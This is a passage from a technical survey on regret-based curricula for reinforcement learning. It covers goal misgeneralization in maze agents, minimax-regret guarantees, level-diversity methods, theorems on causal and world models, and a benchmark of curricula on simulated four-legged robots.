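| Goes to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Goes to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |

No real run of random training maximizes the average return exactly. If a run can end anywhere within 0.01 of the best average, it can end with the mouse that goes to the corner. In general, a policy that is best for the proxy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on distinguishing levels, so it loses at most α on average. Training that comes within ε of the best average can therefore end with this policy whenever α ≤ ε.

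The loss shows up when the mix of levels changes. If 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing and the policy loses more than 0.8 on each, it loses more than 0.72 on average.

This theorem shows only that misgeneralization is possible. A mouse that goes to the cheese also satisfies the training objective, and whether training produces that mouse or one that pursues a proxy depends on which behavior the network learns more easily. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn because they often rely on simpler features or provide reward more frequently.

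Minimax regret rules out the mouse that goes to the corner. Let R* be the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve. A student whose policy is within ε of this minimum has regret of at most R* + ε on every level. If the student can see which level it is on, R* is zero, because a single policy can act optimally on every level. The student's regret is then at most ε on every level, so its average regret is at most ε under any mix of levels. A policy that loses more than ε on any level fails this condition, however rare that level was in training.

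At the same tolerance of ε = 0.01, a student trained on average return can therefore fail completely on 1% of levels, while one trained on minimax regret can lose only 0.01 on each level. The proof also doesn't use the proxy goal, so the designer doesn't have to guess which proxy the student might learn. If the student is within ε of its best response and an imperfect teacher's levels are within δ of the highest regret, the student still loses at most ε + δ.

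The bound still permits proxy goals that reduce the return only slightly. With a discount factor of 0.999, a mouse that reaches the cheese in 10 steps earns a discounted return of 0.991. If it visits the corner first and takes 40 steps, it earns 0.962. A student within 0.05 of minimax regret could make this detour every time.

### When the student can't see the whole level

The proof needs R* to be zero, which can fail if two levels look alike but require different actions, as in the T-mazes of the previous section. For a deployment distribution Λ, let r(Λ) be the lowest average regret that any available policy can achieve. The student's average return is then guaranteed to be only within

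ε + R* − r(Λ)

of the best available policy's return. This follows from the earlier identity, which splits average regret into an avoidable and an irreducible part. The student's total regret on Λ is at most R* + ε, and subtracting the irreducible part r(Λ) leaves the avoidable loss.

In the T-maze example, R* is 1. If the student faces only ordinary mazes after training, r(Λ) is 0 and the bound allows a loss of 1 + ε, which is more than the 0.9 that the cheese is worth in those mazes. The bound therefore does not rule out a mouse that always ignores the cheese. The refinement that Beukman and colleagues proposed would address this weakness.

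### Tests in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in worlds where the agent sees the whole 13×13 maze, unlike the students in the earlier maze experiments, who saw only a 5×5 patch. In Cheese in the Corner, the proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In Keys and Chests, only opening a chest earns a reward, and each chest uses up a key. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key wastes time.

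The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹, and also tried 0 and 1. They compared domain randomization with robust PLR, which replays high-regret levels, and ACCEL, which also edits them. To estimate regret, they subtracted the student's latest average return on a level from either of two figures:

- the highest return the student had ever achieved on that level
- the exact best return, which they calculated with a program that solves the level.

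The second figure is easy to compute in the two cheese worlds because it requires only the shortest path. In Keys and Chests, the program had to compare 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests.

With random training, agents needed about 10% distinguishing levels to learn the right goal in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. Agents trained with too few distinguishing levels still did well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy on distinguishing ones, so their low scores there came from the wrong goal, not a lack of skill.

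In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method learned the right goal when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the random levels, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three worlds at every positive share tested. Training for 200 million steps, with one new level for every 128 steps, uses about 1.6 million random levels. At a share of 10⁻⁵, only about 16 of these would be distinguishing, but ACCEL could store the few it found and fill its buffer with edited copies.

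The regret-based methods took about twice as long to run, but extra computation doesn't explain the whole gap. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers extended random training to 1.5 billion steps. At a share of 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing. At lower shares, they still did worse than agents trained with most regret-based methods for 200 million steps.

The size of the advantage in that world also depends on how often the agent's input repeats each object's position. The input included the dish's position six times and the cheese's once, to make the dish more tempting. When each position appeared only once, all the methods were fairly robust, including random training. Repeating the dish's position hurt random training much more than it hurt the regret-based methods, which suggests that regret helps most when the network has a strong bias toward the proxy.

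None of the methods fully achieved the theorem's guarantee. The researchers tested agents from Cheese in the Corner in one maze, placing the cheese in each of 122 positions, and found that some agents had blind spots. They used only one training run per setting, so the results show that blind spots occur but not how often.

### When the student never finds the cheese

ACCEL did worse than random training in Keys and Chests when it had to estimate the best return from the student's own record. A distinguishing level has only three chests, so the student rarely opens them quickly by chance, and its best return so far can be far below the best possible return. This makes ACCEL underestimate the student's regret on that level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that editing made this worse by letting ACCEL follow the biased estimates further than robust PLR could.

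Regret is especially hard to estimate on distinguishing levels. A student that has learned the proxy moves confidently toward it and may never reach the true goal. The next table shows three scores for a solvable maze with the cheese away from the corner.

| Student's record on the level | Exact regret | Estimate from best past return | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has never reached the cheese | 1 | 0 | 0 |
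| Reached it once by luck, but now never does | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reaches it in 1 attempt out of 20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

In the second row, one accidental success keeps the estimate high until the student learns to reach the cheese reliably.

Regret estimates that rely on a critic face a further problem, because the critic can learn a proxy too. Langosco and colleagues found that their CoinRun critic predicted high returns at the end wall whether or not a coin was visible. The policy had learned something slightly different. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent walked through it, past the place the critic valued most, in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. If a critic predicts success in the corner and the student finds no cheese there, the error looks just like the error on a maze with a sealed goal, so MaxMC and positive value loss would both reject the level.

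Selecting levels by learnability might miss distinguishing levels entirely, because a mouse that always goes to the corner never solves a maze with the cheese far from its route. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted that nobody had studied learnability in this context, so this prediction is an inference from the formula.

The inference is weaker for mazes in which the cheese lies near the route to the corner. The mouse would reach it by accident fairly often, so those mazes would score well, and training on them might teach the mouse to look for cheese farther away. This is plausible because placing coins in the rightmost fifth of CoinRun levels was enough for the agent to learn to collect them anywhere. Similarly, when Abdel Sadek and colleagues restricted the cheese on distinguishing levels to a region around the corner, agents trained with regret-based methods sometimes still learned to find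 cheese throughout the maze. Random training did badly at every region size they tried.

Sampling for learnability would therefore be most likely to fail where a student pursuing the proxy never reaches the true goal by accident. Researchers could check this by running the method in the same three worlds and recording how often it selects distinguishing levels that the student has never solved.

### Levels that the generator never produces

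At α = 0, the generator produces no distinguishing training levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls and the mouse's starting point but not the cheese, so they couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, and ACCEL misgeneralized as a result.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then changed how ACCEL edits levels. In one version, each edit put the cheese in a random place with probability α and in the corner otherwise. This did worse than the original edits. At α = 0.001, about 999 of every 1,000 edited copies of a distinguishing level would have the cheese back in the corner, so ACCEL couldn't multiply the few distinguishing levels it found. In another version, every edit put the cheese in a random place. ACCEL then filled its buffer with distinguishing levels and learned the right goal even at α = 0.

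This success is less impressive if the designer already suspects that the position of the cheese matters. The designer could then randomize it in the generator, and random training works well in the cheese worlds when every level comes from the distinguishing generator. ACCEL has an advantage when nobody knows which feature matters. If each edit changed one of 50 features at random, about 2% of the edited levels would differ in the decisive feature, and their high regret would keep them in the buffer.

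No method of choosing levels can help if no available level distinguishes the intended goal from a wrong one. If the cheese is in the corner on every available level, a mouse that goes to the corner has no regret on any of them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if two goals have the same best policies in every training situation, training may produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong one and does very badly in other situations.

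An agent can sometimes learn from new situations after training. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning, without reward information, on levels with the coin in new places, and classifies the result as correct generalization. This approach needs no rewards on those levels, but the agent still needs access to the levels themselves.

### Worst-case return can also produce the wrong goal

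Training against a minimax adversary may not solve the problem. If even one maze has unreachable cheese, all policies tie under the maximin rule, so the rule permits the mouse that goes to the corner, even though that mouse gets a low return when the cheese is elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general form of this result in an appendix to their paper.

Their experiments show a more basic failure. They ran robust PLR and ACCEL, scoring levels by low return instead of high regret. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable for most values of α, compared with about 18% of random levels with the cheese in the corner. The resulting agents did badly even on non-distinguishing levels. This is the same collapse that occurs when an adversary walls in the goal, not a case of a capable agent pursuing the wrong goal.

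### The reward has to be right on rare levels

The guarantee applies to the reward as the designer wrote it. If the program rewards the mouse for reaching the corner, a mouse that goes there and ignores the cheese has zero regret under that reward, and regret-based training will reinforce the mistake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore assume that the reward is reliable on distinguishing levels, and acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases.

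This is a demanding assumption because the designer may never have considered those cases. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted yellow things or lines, and the training reward did not distinguish between the two. A teacher could create levels with both objects, but someone would still have to decide which one to reward.

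A regret-based teacher may also magnify errors in the reward. Suppose the program wrongly rewards a harmful shortcut on one level in 100,000. Random training would draw that level about 16 times in 1.6 million draws. A student that didn't take the shortcut would have high measured regret there, so the teacher would select the level far more often and train the student to take it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from the mechanism that lets ACCEL find rare distinguishing levels.

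Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope that regret-based training will improve as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable teacher should be better at finding or building rare levels with high regret. Such a teacher would be better at finding distinguishing levels, but also at finding errors in the reward, so designers would need some way to check the reward on the levels it selects. The researchers suggest treating the true goal as uncertain on rare levels and looking for ways to encourage safe behavior there.

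Even with a correct reward, a bound on regret doesn't show whether an agent does more good than harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that an agent can fall short of the optimum and still be useful. They propose comparing it with what would happen if nobody deployed an agent. If the best possible return is 1, an agent with a regret of 0.1 gets a return of 0.9. That agent is very useful if the return without any agent would be 0, but it makes things worse if that return would be 0.95.

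### How early goals affect later ones

The theorems compare policies at the end of training, but a student may pursue several goals in turn during training. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a version of Cheese in the Corner without interior walls. The cheese was in a random place on 40% to 70% of levels and in the corner on the rest.

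The agents typically learned in stages. At first they moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Many then learned to head for the corner, passing through the cheese if possible. Finally they went directly to the cheese. The changes between stages were fairly sudden, and some runs skipped the middle stage. An agent could therefore still favor the corner after training for a while on many distinguishing levels, and stopping at that point would leave it with the wrong goal.

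Elliott and colleagues explain the stages as a trade-off between regret and complexity. They measure a policy's complexity by a number λ, which is lower when more of the nearby settings of the network's weights do about equally well. In their theory of an idealized learner that has seen n episodes, a simpler policy with higher regret stays ahead roughly as long as

(n / ln n) × (difference in regret) < difference in λ.

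In their experiments, λ averaged 126 in the middle stage and 329 in the final one, a difference of 203. If ignoring the cheese raised average regret by 0.1, the theory would predict a switch after about 20,000 episodes. If it raised average regret by 0.01, the switch would take about 250,000.

This suggests a second way a regret-based teacher could help. A student that ignores the cheese loses more reward on average when distinguishing levels are more common, so a teacher that selects more of them should shorten the time the student spends pursuing the corner. The figures are only illustrative, because λ depends on the training levels and the theory assumes a fixed distribution of levels. Elliott and colleagues also say that the link between their idealized learner and ordinary gradient training remains an open problem.

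An early goal may also affect the student's behavior after the student learns a new one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object with a particular color and shape in small mazes. They then trained copies of these agents to find a second object, and tested all the agents in mazes with pairs of objects. After the second stage, the agents still favored features of the first object, even when the second object didn't share them. If the two objects shared one feature, the agents came to value that feature more and valued the second object's new feature less than they otherwise would have.

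By analogy, a mouse that first trains with the cheese in the corner might keep some preference for the corner after the teacher starts moving the cheese. But in the runs behind these findings, the first object was absent during the second stage, so continuing to value it did not reduce the agents' reward. In the maze, the corner is still there when the cheese is elsewhere, and a mouse that goes to it loses reward. Regret-based training should therefore weaken the old preference on levels where it lowers reward. It would not penalize a preference that never lowers reward within the level space, and that preference could still affect what the mouse does outside that space.

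## Whether regret-based curricula supply enough variety

How an agent behaves outside its level space depends partly on how varied its training was. Variety could mean many different levels within the level space, a level space wide enough to include what the agent meets after training, or many different goals. A regret-based teacher can choose among levels, but the designer fixes the level space and usually the goal.

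### Near-copies in the buffer

A level's regret score doesn't depend on what else is in the buffer. If a student can't yet find its way out of long dead ends, every solvable maze that leads it into one has high regret, so PLR may store dozens of mazes that exercise the same weakness. ACCEL makes this more likely because it copies high-regret levels and changes only a few tiles in each copy.

The problem partly corrects itself, since regret falls on all of these mazes once the student learns to leave dead ends. But each copy keeps its old score until the student replays it, so with 50 copies in the buffer, the student could spend dozens of episodes on a skill it already has. If the regret is irreducible, as in the T-mazes, the copies can keep their high scores indefinitely.

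Li, Varakantham and Li (2023), in *Generalization through Diversity*, argue that if two high-regret levels are very similar, training on one makes training on the other unnecessary. This claim is too strong, because a network usually needs many similar episodes to learn a skill. But the concern is reasonable, and to address it, their method, DIPLR, adds a measure of the distance between levels to PLR.

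Researchers considered comparing the levels' parameters to measure variety but rejected the idea. Eight parameters control the terrain in the two-legged walker's courses, but the simulator draws the details at random, so two courses with identical parameters can differ a lot. The designer would also have to decide how to weigh a difference in gap width against a difference in roughness.

DIPLR compares two environments by the situations the student meets in each and the actions it takes there. It measures the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of experiences, which is the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to match the other. For example, if the student visits positions 1, 2 and 3 in one corridor and positions 2, 3 and 4 in another, the distance is 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence would be infinite here, because position 1 never occurs in the second corridor.

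A level's diversity score is its distance from the nearest other level in the buffer, so a near-copy scores close to zero. DIPLR turns the ranking by this score into a probability P<sub>D</sub> and mixes it with the regret-based probability P<sub>R</sub>:

P<sub>replay</sub> = ρP<sub>D</sub> + (1 − ρ)P<sub>R</sub>.

In mazes, DIPLR beat robust PLR by more than 20% on aggregate scores over ten runs. It also did best on all six types of walker test course. A version of DIPLR that ignored regret (ρ = 1) did at least as well as robust PLR in mazes overall and beat it on five of the six types of walker course.

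### Novelty compared with past training

DIPLR compares a level only with others in the current buffer, so a level can look new even if the student has practiced many like it before. It also has to compare every pair of stored levels, about 500,000 comparisons for a buffer of 1,000. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (Teoh, Li and Varakantham, 2025) addresses both problems with a method called CENIE.

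CENIE keeps a record of the student's recent states and actions and fits a probability density p to them, using a mixture of Gaussian distributions. It then scores a level by how improbable the student's experience there is under this density:

novelty(θ) = −(1/n) Σ<sub>t</sub> ln p(x<sub>t</sub>),

where x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>n</sub> are the state–action pairs from the student's play on level θ. CENIE discards the oldest experience from its record, so a situation that the student hasn't met for a long time counts as new again. It combines novelty with regret in the same way that DIPLR combines distance with regret.

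Over five training runs, adding CENIE improved ACCEL in all eight test mazes and robust PLR in seven. It also improved each method on five of the six kinds of walker course. The next table gives average returns on the 20 Formula One circuits used earlier.

| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 105 |
| Domain randomization | 214 |
| Robust PLR | 392 |
| Robust PLR, novelty only | 465 |
| DIPLR | 499 |
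| Robust PLR with novelty and regret | 553 |

The combined method leads robust PLR by nearly four standard errors of the difference. It leads DIPLR by only about 1.4, and novelty alone leads regret alone by about the same. The size of the lead over robust PLR also depends on which baseline result is used, since Jiang and colleagues reported a score of 534 for robust PLR on the same circuits after slightly less training, almost as high as the best result here.

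CENIE helped most when the teacher drew its levels at random. In 51×51 mazes, it raised robust PLR's success rate from under 10% to nearly 50%, but made little difference to ACCEL. The baseline was again weak, since Parker-Holder and colleagues had reported 25% for robust PLR in mazes of this size. With PLR, novelty alone beat regret alone in six of the eight smaller mazes, but with ACCEL it did slightly worse. On the walker's courses, novelty alone matched regret with PLR and did worse with ACCEL. Teoh and colleagues suggest that exploration matters more in mazes, where the student earns nothing until it reaches the goal.

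These results don't show that variety matters more than regret. Both papers estimate regret with positive value loss, which Rutherford and colleagues found to be a poor guide to the levels a student could learn from. Neither tests variety alongside true regret, so variety may partly be making up for a bad estimate. The variety and regret scores also overlap, because a critic predicts badly in unfamiliar situations and its errors can raise positive value loss. In car racing, the buffer's total estimated regret was the same or slightly higher with CENIE, even though CENIE gave regret less weight.

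Wider experience also doesn't guarantee a better agent. Teoh and colleagues projected the walker's states and actions onto a two-dimensional map and measured the share of cells each method reached. CENIE raised this share from 43.4% to 55.3% for robust PLR and from 42.5% to 47.6% for ACCEL. But ACCEL's agents did better than robust PLR's on new courses, despite covering slightly less of the map. Teoh and colleagues attribute this to ACCEL's gradual increase in difficulty.

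Both diversity measures also depend on what the current student does. Two mazes count as similar if the student gets stuck at the same point in both, even if everything beyond that point differs. A maze whose goal is walled off can still give the student unfamiliar experiences, so a teacher that ignores regret may select it.

### What the level space leaves out

A curriculum can train a student only on levels that the designer's parameters can produce. The minimax-regret guarantee doesn't cover other levels either, because it takes the maximum regret only over Θ.

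Agents can still succeed on some levels that their training generator couldn't produce. Car-racing agents drove on Formula One circuits that were too complex for the generator (Singapore's would need more than 20 control points), presumably because the bends and straights resembled those in training. Transfer was weaker when the new feature was less familiar. In the five-parameter walker experiment, for example, ACCEL's agents did much worse on stairs, which were absent from their training, than on the obstacles it included.

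Adding parameters widens the level space but makes useful levels harder to find by chance. Suppose a useful course requires every parameter to be in a particular tenth of its range. One random course in 100,000 qualifies with five parameters, but only one in 100 million with eight. ACCEL's small edits can make such courses easier to reach, as with long corridors in mazes.

*Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) presents SHED, a method that uses a trained teacher to choose training levels. SHED periodically tests the student on a fixed set of levels, and the teacher uses the scores to set the parameters of the next training level. Examples of how students' scores change are slow to collect, because the student must train for a while before the teacher gets the result of each choice, so a diffusion model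 generates additional artificial ones. The paper reports better results than ACCEL and PAIRED when the number of training levels is limited. However, the teacher first has to learn from training many students, so the method makes most sense for someone who will train many more.

SHED's theory shows that a finite set of test levels can represent a student's abilities if small changes in a level's parameters cause only small changes in performance. A simple way to build such a set is to divide each parameter's range into intervals. With ten intervals per parameter, eight parameters require 100 million test levels, so in practice SHED uses a random sample. The assumption that small changes have small effects can fail in mazes, where one extra wall can seal off the goal.

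A wider range of environments can make training worse. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, trained agents that take in both images and text, using a pool of 200 kinds of environment. With total computation fixed, adding more kinds did not steadily improve performance and sometimes reduced it. An agent trained on a mixture of environments scored 10.7% lower on average than agents trained separately on each one. When text replaced the images, the gap was only 1.3%. With images, the updates from different environments more often pushed the network's weights in opposing directions.

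Zhu and colleagues then selected 30 environments that together required all 72 core abilities. Their selection rule favored new abilities and penalized both overlap and opposing updates. Training on these 30 could beat training on all 200. This suggests that distance and novelty scores miss whether an unfamiliar level interferes with what the student learns elsewhere, although the curriculum was not regret-based and its environments differ far more than mazes with different walls.

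### Designing tasks and levels together

The maze methods vary the walls but keep the same task. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) introduces ATLAS, which extends robust PLR and ACCEL to choose the task and the level together. ATLAS represents each task as a reward machine, a diagram of stages and the events that lead from one to the next. For "go to a ball, then go to a red square," the machine moves to its second stage when the agent faces a ball. When the agent then faces a red square, the machine reaches its final stage and gives a reward of 1.

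The student receives its view of the level, a description of the machine, and the machine's current stage. The levels have up to six rooms, with colored objects and locked doors, and the tasks have one to five steps. When the generator drew tasks and levels independently, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable, because a task may require a red door in a level that has none.

Agents trained with domain randomization learned to solve almost nothing, whereas those trained with robust PLR and ACCEL did well. Both of these methods came to favor solvable pairs of tasks and environments, which eventually made up nearly 100% of their buffers. The two methods did about equally well on average, but ACCEL usually did better on the hardest pairs. A version of ACCEL that began with one room, one object and a one-step task produced agents about as capable as the others, so edits alone could build up the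 complexity.

A second experiment shows that most of this advantage came from filtering out impossible pairs of levels and tasks. The researchers changed the generator so that each task involved only objects that appeared in its level, which raised the share of solvable pairs to 83.4%. Domain randomization then solved about 92% of the hand-designed test problems, as many as the regret-based methods, which had gained only 1% to 3% from the change.

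ACCEL still did significantly worse when its edits could change only the tasks or only the levels, rather than both. Its performance also fell by about 40% when it made one edit at a time instead of several. When tasks offered more than one route to completion, robust PLR still did much better than domain randomization, but its success rate on the hand-designed problems was about 35% lower than when tasks were simple sequences.

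Training on many tasks also makes it harder for the student to ignore the stated goal. If the same level comes with different tasks, a student that always heads for the nearest ball will fail some of them. However, the set of tasks is limited, as the level space is, because every task in ATLAS is built from four kinds of command: going to an object, opening a door, picking something up, and putting one thing next to another.

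### What robustness to new conditions requires

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) take up a more general question: what must an agent have learned if it copes with a wide range of changes? They describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a graph with arrows from causes to effects and a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes. The agent observes some of these variables, makes one decision, and receives a utility. The theorem assumes the following:

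- The decision does not affect the utility by changing the environment.
- The best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment, so at least some changes to them require a different policy.
- The agent knows which change has occurred, and its regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule, such as setting it to a given value, without regard to the other variables. A mixture applies several interventions with set probabilities.

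Under these conditions, the agent's policies determine an approximate causal model of the variables that influence the utility. When δ is small, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the model may omit weak causal links. At δ = 0 the model is exact. The theorem holds for almost all such tasks, and the only exceptions are those with finely tuned combinations of probabilities and utilities.

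The earlier fruit example shows how a policy can reveal a probability. The agent can't see which fruit is correct, and the apple is the better choice only if it is correct more than 10/13 of the time. Suppose the designer makes the apple correct in an extra fraction q of episodes, chosen at random, and tells the agent what q is. If a is the apple's original probability, an optimal agent switches from the banana to the apple when

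q + (1 − q)a = 10/13.

An observer who sees the switch at q = 3/13 can solve for a and get 0.7. An agent with a regret of up to 0.13 might switch a little early or late, putting the observer's estimate off by up to about 0.014. The general proof uses many such switches to recover the other probabilities and the direction of the arrows.

Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an accurate enough causal model lets one find low-regret policies after such changes. The first assumption excludes most reinforcement learning, because a student's actions change its situation. But *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect the environment.

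### What pursuing many goals requires

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for an agent that pursues many goals in one environment. The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities must stay fixed, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent observes the state fully and follows a deterministic policy that takes the goal as an input. The agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible for every goal that is a sequence of at most n subgoals or a choice between such sequences.

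Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. For n > 1, the agent's policy determines an estimate of P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, this limit is 0.24 for goals of up to 11 subgoals and 0.07 for goals of up to 101. An agent that can pursue longer sequences must therefore have learned a more accurate model.

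In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals for a fixed number of attempts at an action. One requires the outcome to occur at most k times, and the other requires more than k. The agent's first move shows which goal it chose. With 20 attempts and a true probability of 0.35, an optimal agent's choice switches when k is around 7. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes does not need a model of these probabilities, and Richens and colleagues prove that its policy may reveal nothing about them.

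Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) covers agents that randomize or see only part of the state, as long as δ is below one-half. The goals must still refer to the true states. If they refer only to what the agent observes, the agent may not need to know the underlying world. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that an agent with low average regret must also learn a world model, even if its regret is not low on every task.

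Coping with new environments requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose two variables always change at the same moment. An agent can plan for any goal if it knows how likely each combination is, even if it doesn't know which variable causes the other. But if someone intervenes on one, the agent needs to know whether the other will change too.

### What regret-based training provides

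The theorems start from an agent that already performs well under wide variation. The table compares their assumptions with what regret-based training can provide.

| | Causal-model theorem | World-model theorem | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | All mixtures of local interventions | Goals with up to n subgoals, in one environment | Levels in one level space |
| Reward | One utility function | Many goals | Usually one reward function |
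| Extra input to the agent | Which change occurred | The goal | Usually none |
| Performance | Regret of at most δ, by assumption | At least 1 − δ times the best, by assumption | Near-minimal worst-case regret, if training reaches an equilibrium |

A student can achieve minimax regret without learning the environment's probabilities, whether or not it can see the missing information about the level. In the fruit example, a student that doesn't know q minimizes its worst-case regret by eating the banana with probability 10/13. This policy depends only on the two rewards, so we can't infer from it how often the apple is correct. If the student can instead see which fruit is correct, it always chooses well and has zero regret, but the best policy no longer depends on the probabilities, so the theorem doesn't apply.

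A student with memory might work out during an episode which conditions it faces. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies this case and notes that the earlier theorems give the agent its task or the change in its environment as an input. Without that input, anything the agent knows about its world must be in its memory of the episode.

ATLAS comes closer to the world-model theorem's setting because its student receives many goals. But it changes the level from one episode to the next, shows the student only part of each level, and uses tasks of at most five steps. The theorem also requires every state to be reachable from every other, and some actions in ATLAS are irreversible. For example, one test problem becomes unsolvable if the agent unlocks the wrong door.

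Neither theorem explains how training could produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that rewarding robustness gives an agent a reason to learn a causal model, but the agent still can't learn one that its training data don't determine. If two features always vary together in the level space, an agent usually can't tell from their joint frequencies which one causes the other. The designer may have to make each feature vary independently, for example by moving the cheese without moving the corner. A curriculum can make these informative levels more common only if the level space contains them.

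## Whether the results hold outside small mazes

Most of the comparisons so far used mazes, a driving game or a two-legged walker in two dimensions. In October 2026, Gilewicz and colleagues published a broader test. They trained five simulated four-legged robots with each of fourteen curricula, using five random seeds for each combination, for a total of 350 runs. The curricula included domain randomization, robust PLR, ACCEL, PAIRED and a terrain curriculum that robotics teams already use.

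### Fourteen curricula on five robots

Eight parameters define each level's terrain, including its slope, the height of its stairs and the width of its gaps. An episode succeeds if the robot walks a minimum distance from its starting point without falling. The student can't see the terrain, although its critic can during training. The researchers can also shrink any level toward flat ground. At difficulty 0.25, every slope, step and gap is a quarter of its full size.

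They tested the five robots on random levels at difficulties of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and on a held-out set of regular terrains, such as staircases and trenches, that no curriculum included. For each of the 20 combinations of robot and test set, they defined a top group containing the method with the highest average success rate and every method whose average was not significantly lower at the 5% level.

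No method was in all of them. The terrain curriculum was in 13, ACCEL was in 11, and uniform domain randomization and robust PLR were in none. The original PAIRED was in one, on Boston Dynamics' Spot at difficulty 0.25, where all fourteen methods scored between 14.1% and 17.9%.

The terrain curriculum draws 256 random levels at the start and changes only their difficulty during the run. A level's difficulty goes up by 0.1 if at least half of its 32 robots succeed, and down by 0.1 if they cover less than half the distance they were told to walk. This keeps each level close to the hardest version that the student passes about half the time. The result therefore partly supports the idea behind learnability, although the curriculum never ranks levels against each other.

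The next table gives success rates for two of the robots, Unitree's Go1 and Google's Barkour.

| Training levels | Go1, random (0.25) | Go1, held-out | Barkour, random (0.25) | Barkour, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| Easy random (difficulty 0.1) | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| Random, mixed difficulty | 61.2% | 42.5% | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| Terrain curriculum | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |
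| Robust PLR | 45.9% | 38.3% | 33.5% | 37.0% |
| Robust PLR, scored by learnability | 45.1% | 40.5% | 31.1% | 45.2% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% | 54.7% | 38.3% |
| PAIRED | 28.9% | 37.3% | 23.0% | 27.1% |

### How much an easy start explains

Lowering the difficulty of the training levels raised the success rate on Go1's random test levels from 34.9% to 61.6%. ACCEL also starts from easy levels, but it reached only 53.7%, so its editing and selection of levels added nothing there.

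This comparison favors easy training, because a test level at difficulty 0.25 is much closer to a training level at 0.1 than to one at 1. But uniform sampling did badly even on full-difficulty levels, the kind it trained on. Barkour students trained at a difficulty of 0.1 succeeded on these levels 2.4% of the time, and students trained at full difficulty only 1.0%. This is probably because a beginner falls too soon on most full-difficulty levels to learn much from them.

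Selection contributes more on held-out terrain. The staircases there have steps of 2 to 8 cm (before scaling to each robot's size), while the easy training levels have no step higher than 0.8 cm. Students trained with ACCEL outscored those trained on easy random levels by 6.5 points on Go1 and by 10 points on Barkour.

Mixed-difficulty levels are a tougher comparison because they also include hard terrain, but without selecting levels. On Go1's held-out terrain, ACCEL led uniform sampling by 14.9 points, and mixed difficulty alone accounted for 12.3 of them. Mixed difficulty matched about three-quarters of ACCEL's lead on Barkour, half on Unitree's Go2 and a quarter on Spot. On W01-TEK, a robot built at Wrocław University of Science and Technology, mixed difficulty did slightly better than ACCEL. The range of difficulty therefore explains much of ACCEL's advantage on most of these robots,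 but not all of it.

Comparing robust PLR with uniform sampling better isolates the effect of level selection, because both draw from the same full-difficulty levels. At difficulty 0.25, robust PLR did significantly better on Go1 and Barkour but not on the other three robots.

The ranking on random levels also did not predict the ranking on held-out terrain. On Go1, Go2 and Barkour, the best method on random levels was not the best on held-out terrain. Testing only on random levels would have ruled out Barkour's best method on held-out terrain, robust PLR scored by learnability, because it solved only 31.1% of the random levels at difficulty 0.25.

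### Regret and learnability on the robots

Two pairs of methods in the benchmark differ only in how they score levels. With robust PLR, scoring by learnability gave a higher average on held-out terrain than scoring by positive value loss for all five robots, most clearly for Barkour (45.2% against 37.0%) and Spot (15.4% against 10.2%). With a version of ACCEL that also enlarges terrain features, positive value loss did better for four of the five. Which way of scoring works better therefore seems to depend on the search method that uses it, at least when regret is only an estimate.

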